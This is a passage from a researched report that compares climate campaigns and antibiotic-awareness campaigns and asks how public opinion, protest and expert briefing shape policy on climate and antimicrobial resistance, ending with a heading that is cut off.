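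In the United States, Rebecca Bromley-Trujillo and John Poe found in 2020 that states where climate change was more salient adopted more climate policies. *The Political Economy of State Climate Policy*, an unpublished conference paper from April 2026, examines the same question for laws passed up to 2025. These studies make it unlikely that politicians simply ignore the public on climate change, but they don't show how a campaign could change what the public wants.

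### How far messages move people

Some campaigns still rely on the information deficit idea. Seddon's *Why MPs want the public told the truth about climate and nature* reports that on 16 November 2026, more than 75 MPs considered a petition for a televised national briefing on climate and nature.

The best evidence on the effect of a single message comes from a *megastudy*, an experiment that tests many treatments at once on comparable groups. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 treatments suggested by experts on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Some participants read that nearly all climate scientists agree about climate change. Others read about its effects near their home, saw frightening facts about it, or wrote a letter for a child to read as an adult. A control group received none of these treatments.

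The effects on opinion were small. The letter raised policy support the most, by 2.6%, while making the problem feel closer to home raised belief in climate change the most, by 2.3%. Frightening facts increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media, which takes little effort, by 12.1%. Most of the gains came from people who weren't sceptical to begin with.

Vlasceanu and colleagues also gave participants a chance to do something that took effort. They could work through pages of tedious number-checking, and the researchers paid for a tree to be planted for each page they finished. None of the 11 treatments increased the number of trees, and several reduced it. (Some participants may simply have been tired, since the treatments themselves took time.)

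The researchers tested single messages and measured their effects immediately. A campaign that people see hundreds of times might have a larger effect, as Besley and Yeo would argue, or its effect might fade between exposures. But even a lasting gain of 2.6% would matter little to an MP unless more supporters also began to base their vote on the issue.

### Fridays for Future

Protest might do more than messages, because it shows politicians which people care enough to give up a day. Fridays for Future, the school strikes that grew out of Greta Thunberg's protest outside the Swedish parliament in 2018, drew especially large crowds in Germany. In the European election of May 2019 the German Greens won 20.5% of the vote, nearly double their share in 2014. The strikes are one of many possible causes of that increase, as is a severe drought the previous summer.

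In *The Power of Youth* (2022), Marc Fabel, Matthias Flückiger, Markus Ludwig and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the strikes. They combined records of nearly 4,000 protests with mobile phone data on people's movements to estimate how many people from each area took part. Areas that lean Green tend to produce more protesters, which would exaggerate the effect in a simple comparison, so they used several statistical methods to deal with this. They concluded that a stronger local movement won the Greens more votes in state and national elections, in 2019 and afterwards.

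Most of the strikers were too young to vote, so other people must have changed their votes. The researchers found signs that children had influenced their parents. Local newspapers also covered the environment more, and Green politicians posted more about the climate on social media. Those posts are a change in what politicians said, but the Greens were the party that needed the least persuading.

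Christopher Barrie, Thomas Fleming and Sam Rowan studied 2.4 million tweets by 553 British MPs of all parties and about 150,000 records of parliamentary speech from 2017 to 2019. After a climate protest in their constituency, MPs said more about the climate online, but what they said in Parliament did not change. A tweet takes an MP almost no effort, so this is a weak response, though Willis and Westlake's later interviews with MPs suggest it may be the start of a stronger one.

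Disruptive protest doesn't seem to put people off the cause itself. Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl (2024) compared Germans who answered a survey just before a climate protest with those who answered just after. Concern about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher afterwards, and they found no drop after confrontational protests such as road blockades. The comparison is fairly convincing because the timing of interviews is close to random, but it provides little evidence about whether the extra concern lasted.

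Whether the strikes changed German law is harder to establish. The government agreed a package of climate measures on 20 September 2019, the same day that 1.4 million people, by the organisers' count, marched across the country. But ministers had begun work on the package months earlier, partly because Germany was about to miss targets it had agreed with other EU countries. The package included a carbon price on heating and transport fuels, starting at €10 a tonne. Some of the measures needed approval from the upper house, which represents the state governments. The Greens belonged to most of those governments and helped to get the starting price raised to €25.

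In that case, votes for a party clearly led to stricter policy. But most of the Greens' state coalitions dated from before the strikes, so the strikes were only partly responsible. The surge in support for the Greens also faded. They won about 15% of the vote in the 2021 national election and 11.6% in 2025, by which time security and the economy had replaced the climate as voters' main worries.

### What politicians think the public wants

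Politicians can respond only to the opinion they perceive. At the 2024 United Nations Environment Assembly, where governments negotiate environmental agreements, researchers asked 191 attendees what share of the world's population would say they were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change. The average guess was 37% (Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti, 2025, *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute*). In a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, which Peter Andre and colleagues published in 2024, 69% said they were willing.

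The attendees included politicians, staff of international bodies and at least 24 active negotiators, according to Oxford Martin School's *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action, Oxford research finds* (2025). Their expertise didn't prevent them from underestimating public support. Members of the public made the same mistake in the survey by Andre and colleagues, guessing 43% on average. The attendees' result doesn't prove that they misjudge their own voters, because few of them answer to "the world's population" at an election.

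Americans also underestimate each other's support for climate policy. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) reports a survey of 6,119 people in which 66% to 80% supported each of several major climate policies. On average, respondents guessed that only 37% to 43% of Americans did.

Part of this underestimate could come from guesswork, because someone who has no idea and says 50% will underestimate anything that most people support. But that wouldn't explain guesses as low as 37%, so something must also be giving people a misleading impression.

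Politicians get their impression of public opinion from the people who contact them. In early 2025 Lisa-Maria Tanase, then a doctoral researcher at Cambridge, asked 100 British MPs to estimate public support for four climate policies and compared their answers with an Ipsos poll of 4,201 adults. The MPs underestimated support for all four, by about 7 percentage points for help with making homes more energy-efficient and by 15 or more for taxes on frequent flyers and on red meat and dairy. A former MP told Tanase that there may have been a silent majority for wind farms and higher petrol taxes, but "if there was, these people were mighty quiet", according to a news report republished by EIC, an energy trade association.

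Tanase found that politicians put most trust in letters and conversations with constituents. This is partly reasonable, since people who write letters are more likely than others to vote on an issue. But it gives extra weight to opponents of a wind farm, who know exactly what they would lose. Wilhelm Hofmann, a psychologist at Bochum, says that politicians in Germany particularly underestimate support for the policies regarded as most effective, according to osna.fm's *Study Reveals Politicians Systematically Underestimate Strong Public Support for Climate Action*.

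The MPs who thought a policy was unpopular were less willing to speak up for it, even after accounting for whether they personally supported it. This is only a correlation, and MPs who have already decided to keep quiet may find it comforting to believe that voters would have objected. But if perceived unpopularity does make politicians keep quiet, a perception gap can sustain itself, because their silence makes the policy look less popular to their colleagues.

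### Would people really pay?

The 69% figure records what people tell an interviewer, and some may say yes because it sounds decent and costs them nothing. Giving 1% of one's income is a serious commitment, at €500 a year for a household on €50,000.

*Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Climate Change* for which researchers surveyed more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States in 2024 and 2025. In one survey, they asked participants whether they would donate 1% of their household income to the environmental charity WWF, and then gave them the chance to do it. While 37% said they were willing, only 4% donated.

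The study also found that participants underestimated how many others would say they supported climate action but overestimated how many had acted. In two further surveys, the researchers told some people that 68% of participants were willing to contribute, others that 4% had donated, and a third group nothing. Correcting people's beliefs about each other did not automatically lead them to do more, although campaigners who publicise the gap between perceived and actual support often hope it will.

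The 4% probably understates political support. One person's donation to WWF makes no visible difference to the climate, so someone can sensibly refuse to donate while voting for a tax that everybody pays. People may also distrust the charity or dislike giving money through a survey. A better test for policy is whether people still support a measure once they know what it would cost them. When Ipsos put the personal costs to respondents in Britain, support fell. Tanase found that MPs expected it to fall much further than it did.

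The delegates misjudged what people say, but their estimates may have been closer to what people would accept in practice. Neither figure measures how voters will react when they have to pay.

### Correcting the politicians

If politicians misjudge public opinion, the simplest remedy is to show them the polls. Tanase tested this with 611 Flemish politicians for a doctoral thesis, *When Politicians Misread the Public* (2025). Some saw poll results for certain climate policies. Others saw those results and were also told either that support had been growing or that politicians tend to misjudge opinion. All of them then estimated support for policies they had not been shown. According to the report republished by EIC, the informed politicians' estimates were about 10 percentage points higher than a control group's, but still about 7 points too low.

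Encouragingly, the correction carried over to other policies. But the result shows only that politicians changed their beliefs about public opinion shortly after reading a poll, not that they changed their own positions. In Flanders, as in Britain, politicians who thought a policy had more public support were more willing to back it, but this is again a correlation. The politicians who opposed a policy underestimated its popularity the most, and they are the ones a campaign most needs to persuade.

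Two American field experiments, neither about the climate, give a better idea of what happens outside a survey. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal the state legislature was about to consider. They sent a randomly chosen half of the 70 members of the lower house the results for their own districts. These members were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

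Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter had less success with a much larger group. They invited 2,346 American legislators to look at an online summary of their constituents' opinions on several issues. Despite repeated reminders, only 11% looked, and they were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

The difference is probably due to what information the legislators received and when. Those in New Mexico received one number about a vote a few days away, on a subject where few of them had a fixed position. Kalla and Porter offered general information about familiar disputes, not timed to a particular vote. Climate policy is now a familiar dispute in most countries, so a poll sent to every politician is unlikely to change many votes. A poll is more likely to change votes if it is sent just before a decision on a little-known measure.

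### Broad support and the price of petrol

Public support for climate action has held up better than politicians' speeches suggest. In an April 2024 survey of 7,819 people in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden, about 10% or fewer in each country thought climate change needed no response, and worry was similar across income groups (Bruegel, *Europeans still want climate action, but don't trust governments to deliver*, 2025). *How public support for climate action remains as robust as ever* (Holder, 2026) reports that opposition to cutting emissions was still a niche position in Britain in mid-2026. Becca Massey-Chase of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a centre-left think tank, calls the supposed backlash against net zero "largely a political myth" (e-mc2.gr, *Rightwing narrative fuelling false belief UK public oppose net zero, study finds*).

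However, people give some other issues more weight than climate change. When Bruegel's respondents picked three priorities for the European Union, the economy and security ranked highest, followed by climate change and immigration, which tied. In all five countries, fewer people than in 2020 wanted to do everything possible to stop climate change, and more wanted to adapt to it. In Germany and Poland, support for doing everything possible fell from just under two-thirds to about half.

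Danielle Deiseroth, who used to run the progressive American polling firm Data for Progress, thinks campaigners mislead themselves with polls. In *I know a misleading climate poll when I see one*, Deiseroth (2026) argues that generic climate messages "always" test well but bring few political benefits because the issue isn't salient to voters. The article responds to a report from the University of California, Santa Barbara, that found talking about the climate helps politicians modestly and advised Democrats to lead with the cost of living while keeping climate on the agenda. Both may be right about what they measured, because survey respondents give a message their full attention, while voters in the month before an election are also hearing about rents and food prices.

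Canada pursued a popular goal through a policy with a visible cost. In 2019 Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced a carbon tax on fuels in provinces without adequate schemes of their own. The tax rose from C$20 a tonne to C$80 by April 2024, when it added about 17.6 cents to a litre of petrol. The government returned about 90% of the money to households in regular payments. The parliamentary budget officer calculated that most households got back more than they paid in carbon tax, though estimates that included wider economic effects were less favourable.

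Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found in 2022 that Canada's rebates had done little to raise support for its carbon tax. In theory, rebates protect a tax by creating the policy feedback that Lockwood finds missing from the British Climate Change Act, and economists had long recommended them for this reason. But many Canadians didn't know how much they received, or that they received anything. The payments went into bank accounts every few months and were easier to overlook than the price of petrol, which drivers see on roadside signs.

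Several provincial governments challenged Canada's federal carbon tax in court and lost at the Supreme Court in 2021. Ontario ordered petrol stations to put stickers on their pumps showing the cost of the tax, until a court struck the order down. The Liberals nevertheless won the elections of 2019 and 2021 with the tax in place. Then inflation rose, and the new Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, made "axe the tax" the main slogan of a national campaign. In October 2023, Trudeau exempted home heating oil from the tax for three years. The exemption mostly helped the Atlantic provinces, where the Liberals held many seats, and it undermined the argument that the rebates already made up for the cost.

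Mark Carney, who had recommended carbon pricing for years as a central banker, replaced Trudeau in March 2025. He had said that the consumer carbon tax had become too divisive, and on his first day as prime minister he cut it to zero from 1 April. The Liberals won the election four weeks after the cut took effect. Trudeau's departure and Donald Trump's threats against Canada had also transformed the race, so nobody can say how many votes the Liberals gained by cutting the tax.

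A perception gap does not easily explain this retreat. Canadians still told pollsters that they worried about the climate, but this tax had become unpopular, and Carney could tell that without a survey. He kept the separate carbon price on large industrial polluters, which few voters had ever noticed and which the Canadian Climate Institute, a research group, expected to cut emissions by considerably more than the tax.

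## Antibiotic awareness campaigns and antimicrobial resistance policy

Campaigns about antimicrobial resistance (AMR) usually ask patients to take fewer antibiotics, and above all to stop requesting them for colds, whereas climate campaigners mostly want citizens to demand laws. Success can therefore mean changing behaviour or changing policy, and a campaign may achieve only one.

Antibiotic awareness campaigns rely heavily on the information deficit model. Antibiotics have no effect on viruses, but many people think they do, and a doctor who is short of time may find it easier to write a prescription than to explain. Campaigners hope that better-informed patients will ask for antibiotics less often and that doctors will then prescribe fewer.

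### France's winter campaigns

In the early 2000s France used more antibiotics than any other country in Europe. More than half of its pneumococci, bacteria that cause pneumonia and ear infections, had become less susceptible to penicillin. The government adopted a national plan in 2001, and from 2002 the national health insurer ran advertisements every winter with the slogan "Les antibiotiques, c'est pas automatique" (antibiotics are not automatic). The aim was to cut use outside hospitals by 25%.

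Sabuncu, David and colleagues (2009), in *Significant Reduction of Antibiotic Use in the Community after a Nationwide Campaign*, analysed 453 million prescriptions that the insurer had reimbursed between July 2000 and March 2007. Doctors prescribe more antibiotics when there is more flu about, so a mild flu season could be mistaken for a successful campaign. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model of the usual seasonal rise and fall to the two years before the campaign. They then estimated how far prescribing in each later winter differed from the model's prediction, adjusting for the number of flu-like illnesses doctors had reported.

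Prescriptions were 8.5% below the expected level in the first campaign winter and 26.5% below it in the fifth, 2006–07 (margin of error 19.6% to 33.5%). They fell in all 22 regions, and the fall was largest among children aged 6 to 15, at 35.8% before adjusting for flu. The statistical link between flu-like illness and antibiotic prescriptions also weakened by 45%, while summer prescribing hardly changed. This pattern is consistent with doctors becoming less willing to treat viruses with antibiotics, and a general decline in medicine-taking would not easily explain it.

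It is less clear whether the advertisements were responsible, because the government did much else at the same time. It sent trained visitors to talk to doctors one to one, issued treatment guidelines and promoted a quick test that shows whether a sore throat is caused by streptococcus. The test may account for much of the fall among older children. New financial rules discouraged doctors from visiting people at home for minor illnesses. Drug companies had few new antibiotics to sell and were probably promoting them less. A vaccine against pneumococcus also arrived in 2002, but few children received it until late 2006, so it can't explain much of the fall.

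The campaign covered all of France, so there was no control group. Huttner and Harbarth (2009), in *Antibiotics Are Not Automatic Anymore*, think the campaign probably caused the fall in antibiotic use, but point out that use also fell in a few European countries without a major campaign. The French study didn't measure whether people had noticed the advertisements or changed their minds.

In 2011, Chahwakilian and colleagues looked separately at how often people saw a doctor and how often they left with a prescription. The share of consultations for respiratory infections that ended in an antibiotic prescription fell by 10.8% at first, but after four years it had risen by 2%. The later reductions in antibiotic use came mostly from people going to the doctor less. People may have learned to manage colds themselves, or the new rules on home visits may have made doctors harder to see.

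France's campaign cost about €500 million over six years, less than the country saved on antibiotics. But Huttner and Harbarth note that Belgium spent only about €400,000 a year on a campaign that was followed by a 36% fall in prescriptions.

France did not sustain its early decline in antibiotic consumption. According to *Knowledge of recommended antibiotic treatments for community-acquired infections in general medical practice*, consumption fell 18.9% between 2000 and 2004, stayed level until 2010 and rose 8.6% by 2020. *Perceptions and attitudes about antibiotic resistance in the general public* reports that two further campaigns, which ran until 2012, achieved less than the first. It also reports that prescriptions fell 18% between 2009 and 2019, so the trend depends partly on whether one counts prescriptions or doses. From 2011, the government also paid general practitioners (GPs) a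 bonus for prescribing less. Even so, only four of 29 European countries had higher consumption than France in 2021.

### England's posters and advertisements

England's 2008 campaign was much smaller. It used posters and leaflets, and its main message was that antibiotics don't help with most coughs and colds. McNulty and colleagues interviewed about 1,700 adults in England before the campaign and a similar number afterwards, with a small comparison group in Scotland. In *The English antibiotic awareness campaigns* (2010), they concluded that there was "little evidence" that the campaign had been effective.

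Before the campaign, 19.2% of respondents said they had seen one of its posters, and 23.7% said so afterwards, so most of those who remembered the posters were presumably thinking of something else. Attitudes to antibiotics for colds didn't change, and about as many people as before said they had asked a doctor for antibiotics. Contrary to the organisers' aims, the share who admitted keeping leftover antibiotics rose from 2.2% to 7%.

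The Keep Antibiotics Working campaign ran in England for three winters from 2017, with advertisements on national television, radio and social media, and leaflets for GPs to hand out instead of prescriptions. Gilham, Casale and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the impact of a national social marketing campaign for antimicrobial resistance*, surveyed at least 1,000 adults before and after each winter. By the end, 74% recognised the campaign when shown its material. The share worried about how resistance might affect them had risen from 39.1% to 50.3%, and more people knew that antibiotics can stop working if taken for the wrong things.

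People's stated intentions changed only briefly. The share who said they were unlikely to ask their GP for antibiotics rose from 72.6% before the campaign to 77.7% after the first winter, but was back to 72% after the third. The share who knew that colds are not treated with antibiotics fell from 67.6% to 60.9%. By then, annual spending had halved, from £3 million in the first year to £1.5 million in the third, and some viewers were tired of the advertisements. Even so, the campaign seems to have missed its main target, since it made people more worried but no less likely to ask for the drugs.

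The campaign may still have helped doctors. After the first winter, 98.9% of GPs who knew about it felt able to refuse most patients who asked for antibiotics unnecessarily, compared with 92.4% of those who didn't. By the third year this difference had disappeared. Antibiotic use in England fell by 15.1% between 2017 and 2021, but for much of that time the COVID-19 pandemic kept people away from surgeries and reduced their exposure to infections, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the campaign.

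Britain also has a scheme called Antibiotic Guardian, which invites people to choose a pledge online, such as asking a pharmacist first about a cold. In *Impact of a United Kingdom-wide campaign to tackle antimicrobial resistance*, Chaintarli, Ingle and colleagues (2016) sent a survey to 9,016 people who had signed up. About 2,500 replied, and 63.4% of them said they were now acting in line with their pledge, up from 30.7% before. However, people who make a pledge and then answer a questionnaire about it are not typical patients.

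### What the reviews found

*The effectiveness of interventions to improve the public's antimicrobial resistance awareness* (Price, Gozdzielewska and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 20 studies of attempts to change what the public knows about resistance or how it uses antibiotics. Seventeen reported a significant effect. Programmes for schoolchildren and parents looked promising. In Moldova, for example, students taught other students about colds and flu, and participating parents were about five times as likely as other parents to say they had not taken antibiotics for a cold.

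For the general public, the results were mixed. Two of the 20 programmes seem to have made matters worse. One tried to stop Latino adults in the United States from taking antibiotics without a prescription, but afterwards people in the area it covered were more likely to take them without one than people elsewhere.

Most of this evidence is weak. Only nine of the 20 studies met the reviewers' standards for design, and even those generally had a high risk of bias. The rest mostly compared people before and after a programme, without a control group. A control group is hard to find for a national campaign, because television reaches everybody at once. Many studies also relied on self-reports collected shortly afterwards, when people who had just been told not to ask for antibiotics may have given the answer they thought was wanted.

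Later research has not solved these problems. Of 41 studies of public campaigns published between 2010 and 2022, only seven used a robust design. Fourteen of the campaigns improved their evaluators' main outcome, often a measure of knowledge. These fourteen tended to focus on a single illness, usually coughs and colds, and to involve doctors or pharmacists as well as the media. *Public Health Interventions to Improve Antimicrobial Resistance Awareness and Behavioural Change* (Parveen, Garzon-Orjuela and colleagues, 2022) updated the 2018 review with 17 newer studies, none of which measured long-term behaviour. The newest review, *Community-based interventions for management of antimicrobial resistance in Europe* (Ekezie, Gogoi and colleagues, 2026), covers 49 studies. Most reported gains in knowledge, but too few followed people long enough to show whether the effects last.

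An Italian study is among the more informative because it had a control group and prescription counts. In the winter of 2011–12, local doctors and pharmacists ran a low-cost campaign in the provinces of Modena and Parma. Formoso and colleagues (2013) compared prescribing there with the rest of the region. Prescribing fell by 11.9% in the campaign provinces and by 7.4% elsewhere, so the campaign may have reduced it by about an extra 4%. But the share of people in the campaign provinces who believed that antibiotics work against viruses rose from 47% to 62%. It also rose in the comparison area, though by less.

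If the campaign caused the extra fall in prescriptions, it can't have done so by teaching the public about viruses. The doctors, who had helped design the campaign, may have changed their own prescribing habits. A British survey from 2007, *Don't wear me out*, had already found no simple link between knowing more about antibiotics and using them more carefully.

### Patients or prescribers?

In the mid-1990s Sweden set up Strama, a network of local groups of doctors, pharmacists and infection specialists, with a national body to coordinate them. The groups show doctors how their prescribing compares with their colleagues' and with the guidelines, and discuss the differences. Later, health authorities began to offer financial rewards for careful prescribing. Sales of antibiotics fell by about 20% between 1995 and 2004, although Sweden already used less than most of Europe.

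*Comparing public attitudes, knowledge, beliefs and behaviours towards antibiotics and antimicrobial resistance* (Hawkins, Scott and colleagues, 2022) compared Sweden with Australia and the United Kingdom, which put more emphasis on public awareness. Outside hospital, Australians took more than twice as many antibiotics per person as Swedes and about 20% more than the British. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that neither consumption nor public knowledge was changing significantly in Australia or the UK, despite years of campaigns.

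British policy combines awareness campaigns with financial incentives. Since 2015 the National Health Service has paid local groups of practices to prescribe fewer antibiotics, and some researchers credit these payments with a fall in use. Australia has relied more on voluntary education for doctors. Australian patients can also see any GP they like, and GPs earn a fee for each consultation, so a GP who refuses a prescription risks losing the patient. Most Swedish GPs, by contrast, are on a salary.

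The Swedish public is not consistently better informed about antibiotics than the public in other countries. In one survey, 92% of Swedes knew that overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, compared with 66% of respondents in a British survey. But only 48% of Swedes knew that antibiotics can have side effects, compared with 84% of Australians. Swedes were also more likely to say they would see another doctor if the first one refused to prescribe (53%, compared with 16% of Australians). If patients' attitudes determined how many antibiotics a country uses, that last difference would lead us to expect higher use in Sweden than in Australia.

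These comparisons rest on limited data. Several of the national figures come from a single survey, the questions were not identical, and the three countries differ in far more than their antibiotic policies. Huttner and Harbarth describe Sweden's programme as having no public campaign, but Hawkins and colleagues mention leaflets and information about local trends as a secondary part of the work. Sweden's experience suggests that a country can reduce antibiotic use without relying much on mass campaigns, but it doesn't show that such campaigns are useless. The French results suggest that a country with very high use can benefit from a campaign, particularly if it also targets doctors.

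Hawkins and colleagues also object to awareness campaigns in general. They argue that when governments measure progress by surveying the public, they treat resistance as a problem caused by ignorant patients. Governments then give less attention to how doctors are paid, how long consultations last and how farmers raise animals, although they have more control over these than over what people believe about viruses.

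### What moved governments

Governments have adopted several policies on antimicrobial resistance that go beyond telling patients and doctors to be careful with antibiotics. Public demand helped with some of these policies, but people who already knew the subject were mainly responsible for getting them adopted.

In January 1986 Sweden became the first country to ban adding small doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster, a practice that dated from the mid-twentieth century. Newspapers had reported that Swedish farmers were feeding their animals about 30 tonnes of antibiotics a year, and shoppers had begun to distrust the meat. The national farmers' federation then asked the government for a ban itself, hoping to win customers back. A law suited the farmers better than a voluntary promise because it bound their competitors too.

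Public opinion mattered in Sweden through what people bought and through the industry's choice to regulate itself. After the ban on antibiotic growth promoters, many pig farms at first had outbreaks of diarrhoea among newly weaned piglets, and vets prescribed more antibiotics to treat them. Farmers then improved housing and hygiene and weaned piglets later. By the end of the 1990s, total antibiotic use in animals had roughly halved. The ban remains in force in 2026 as part of EU law.

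When Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, it got permission to keep its ban on antibiotic growth promoters in animal feed until the end of 1998. After that, it would have to drop the ban or persuade the other members to adopt it. The Swedish government asked a group of scientists to put together the case for the ban. Meanwhile, researchers in Denmark had linked one growth promoter, avoparcin, to bacteria that resisted vancomycin, a last-resort antibiotic in hospitals. The EU banned avoparcin in 1997 and four more growth promoters in 1999. Pfizer, which made one of the four, challenged the ban in court and lost in 2002. The EU banned the remaining antibiotic growth promoters from 2006.

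Experts and officials from a few northern countries led this effort against opposition from drug companies. The "mad cow disease" crisis of 1996 had nothing to do with antibiotics, but it helped them by making Europeans suspicious of what farmers fed to their animals. Since 2022, EU law has also prohibited farmers from using antibiotics routinely to make up for poor hygiene, and from September 2026 the ban on growth promoters also applies to animals raised abroad for export to the EU.

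In 2014 David Cameron, then prime minister, asked Jim O'Neill, a former chief economist of Goldman Sachs, to lead a review of antimicrobial resistance, though voters had not asked for one. England's chief medical officer, Sally Davies, had been warning ministers about resistance and thought an economist would get the attention of people who ignored doctors. The O'Neill Review estimated that by 2050 resistance could kill 10 million people a year and cost the world economy a total of $100 trillion. O'Neill became a Treasury minister in 2015 while still running the review, and the British government used his figures to get resistance onto the agenda of the G20 group of large economies.

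The estimate of 10 million deaths did more for the cause than any advertisement, although it is a shaky number. Marlieke de Kraker, Andrew Stewardson and Stephan Harbarth argued in 2016 that it depended on poor data and on unlikely assumptions about how fast resistance would spread. More recent research put deaths directly due to resistant bacteria at 1.14 million in 2021 and projects nearly 2 million a year by 2050, according to *Evaluation of antibiotic treatment initiation and duration practices in primary care*. (O'Neill also counted resistant malaria and HIV, which explains part of the difference.)

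The review's final report, in 2016, called for a "massive global public awareness campaign", which has not happened. Its proposals on farming and on payments for new drugs had more effect in Britain. Farmers, vets and food companies agreed targets for each kind of livestock, and sales of antibiotics for farm animals fell by more than half in under a decade. The government's current 2024 to 2029 action plan continues much of the review's agenda. But the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, reported in 2025 that the UK had met only one of the five domestic targets in its previous plan, the one for farm animals.

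**Subscriptions for new antibiotics.** Drug companies normally earn more when they sell more. This works badly for a new antibiotic, which doctors should keep in reserve for infections that nothing else can treat. Suppose a hospital system needs 500 courses of such a drug a year and pays £2,000 for each. The company would receive £1 million a year, far too little to recover the cost of developing it. Selling more would speed up resistance to the drug. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and went bankrupt within a year.

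In 2022 the National Health Service in England began paying for two antibiotics by subscription, one from Pfizer and one from the Japanese company Shionogi. Each company gets £10 million a year, however much of its drug doctors use. In 2024 the government extended the model to the whole UK, with payments of £5 million to £20 million a year depending on a drug's value. The scheme is part of the 2024–2029 plan, so it remains government policy in 2026. Few voters have heard of it. Health economists designed it, drug companies wanted it and health officials had to be persuaded that it was worth the money.

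The PASTEUR Act, a bill in the US Congress, would do the same on a larger scale. Senators Michael Bennet, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced it in 2020. It would let the government sign contracts worth between $750 million and $3 billion for each important new antibiotic. Infectious disease doctors and the drug industry support it, and it has had cosponsors from both parties. Critics, including some doctors, say it would reward companies for drugs only slightly better than existing ones.

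Supporters of the PASTEUR Act hoped to add it to a large spending package at the end of 2022, but congressional leaders left it out. The sponsors cut its total cost from $11 billion to $6 billion when they reintroduced it in 2023. It was still stalled in 2026. Hardly anybody campaigns against the bill, but members of Congress don't lose votes for letting it lapse, and other uses for several billion dollars always seem more urgent.

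**The UN declarations.** In 2016 all 193 members of the United Nations signed a declaration on antimicrobial resistance. Diplomats, health officials and scientists had pushed for it, with Britain among the most active governments and the O'Neill figures in regular use. The declaration committed countries to national plans but contained no numerical targets. A second declaration, in September 2024, set a goal of reducing deaths associated with resistant bacteria by 10% by 2030, from 4.95 million in 2019. (That figure includes everyone who died with a resistant infection, whether or not the resistance made the difference. About 1.27 million of those deaths were directly due to it.)

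An early draft of the 2024 declaration also had a target of cutting antibiotic use in farming by at least 30%. Countries with large meat industries objected, and the final text says only that governments will strive to reduce this use "meaningfully". Neither declaration is legally binding. Both were still in effect in 2026, four years before the 2030 deadline.

### Why there is no mass movement

Resistant bacteria kill far more people each year than many problems that prompt mass protests. Specialists have offered several explanations for the lack of protest over antibiotic resistance.

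The terms used for antibiotic resistance can hinder public understanding of it. After three years of the Keep Antibiotics Working campaign, Gilham and colleagues found that 40.5% of respondents in England had never heard of "antimicrobial resistance", while only 7.6% had never heard of "antibiotic resistance". Some people misunderstand even the more familiar term, thinking it means that their own body gets used to the drug. In 2023, Eva Krockow and colleagues tested the common terms on British and American participants and found that "AMR" and "antimicrobial resistance" did particularly badly because they were hard to remember and didn't sound dangerous.

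A better name for antimicrobial resistance would be easy to adopt and might help a little, but climate change became a mass cause despite its fairly dull name.

Victims of resistant infections are also hard to organise. In the 1980s and 1990s, people with HIV often lived for years with the virus, knew what they had and knew others who had it. Groups such as ACT UP in the United States used this to build a movement that changed how the government tested and approved drugs. A resistant infection usually clears up or kills the patient within weeks, and the families of those who die may never learn that resistance played a part.

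Movements also do better with an opponent, such as the oil companies that climate campaigners oppose. The people who contribute to antibiotic resistance include family doctors, farmers and the parents of children with earache, who are unlikely targets. Drug companies are also an unlikely target, because campaigners need them to develop new antibiotics.

Hawkins and colleagues also discuss the possibility that the campaigns themselves discourage political action. A campaign that tells people to finish their pills and avoid unnecessary visits to the doctor gives them a very small role. It doesn't mention growth promoters or drug prices, or suggest that they write to anyone. Market research for Keep Antibiotics Working found that people who knew about resistance tended to see it as a global problem for scientists to solve, which is not very surprising, since nobody had asked them to take political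 action on it.

Experiments on wording have mostly tested whether people will change their own behaviour. In Britain, Roope and colleagues (2020) showed 4,000 adults one of three messages about resistance and found that advice on what people could do for themselves made much more difference than the amount of fear. Of those who read a frightening message without advice, 42.3% said they would be less likely to ask for antibiotics. With advice, the figure was 54.7% for a strongly frightening message and 52.5% for a milder one.

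Like the climate message experiments, this one measured what people said immediately afterwards. Another British experiment showed people an animated film and followed up six weeks later. The viewers still knew more than a control group but were no more inclined to do without antibiotics.

A Swedish experiment has more bearing on policy. Rönnerstrand and Andersson Sundell (2015) asked 981 adults to imagine having an infection and say how long they would wait before taking antibiotics. Those told that other people would wait one day on average were willing to wait 3.3 days, while those told five days were willing to wait 4.3. People seem more willing to delay antibiotics if they think others are doing the same. A binding rule provides that assurance better than an advertisement can, although the researchers didn't ask participants whether they wanted one.

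American consumer groups came closer to a movement by pressuring restaurants instead of politicians. In the 2010s they published scorecards grading fast-food chains on the antibiotics in their meat, and McDonald's, KFC and others promised to buy chicken raised without the drugs that matter most in human medicine. Chicken producers changed quickly. But voluntary promises are easy to withdraw, and in 2023 and 2024 the meat company Tyson and the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A both relaxed theirs.

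Reducing antimicrobial resistance may not require a mass movement. Many of the measures that reduce it are technical and cheap, such as comparing doctors' prescribing, improving hygiene on farms or changing how a health service pays for a few drugs. Officials can take these measures without asking voters to give up anything they would miss. A louder campaign might have made them harder to adopt by turning antibiotics into a party issue, as happened with the Climate Change Act. Sweden, Denmark and, on farms, Britain all made real progress with specialists and industry doing most of the work.

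This argument is convincing for measures that the affected industries can accept, but weaker where somebody powerful would lose money. The target for farming was dropped from the UN declaration, and the PASTEUR Act has gone unfunded since 2020, although Congress could easily find the money if voters cared. The only time governments imposed a continent-wide ban on unwilling drug companies, the public was already anxious about its food.

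Policies without many supporters are easy to cut. The Fleming Fund, which Britain set up in 2015 to help poorer countries track resistant infections, was among the best-known results of the O'Neill era. When the government ended its funding in July 2025 as part of wider cuts to foreign aid, scientists protested but few other people noticed.

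## Briefing state legislators one to one

Specialists got most of the policies on antimicrobial resistance adopted by talking to ministers and officials, so briefing clearly works sometimes. But specialists tend to choose to talk to people who are ready to listen. In 2015 the political scientist Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student at Columbia University, randomly chose which members of an American state legislature would be briefed on which bills, and then checked which bills they had signed.

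### A one-page report and fifteen minutes

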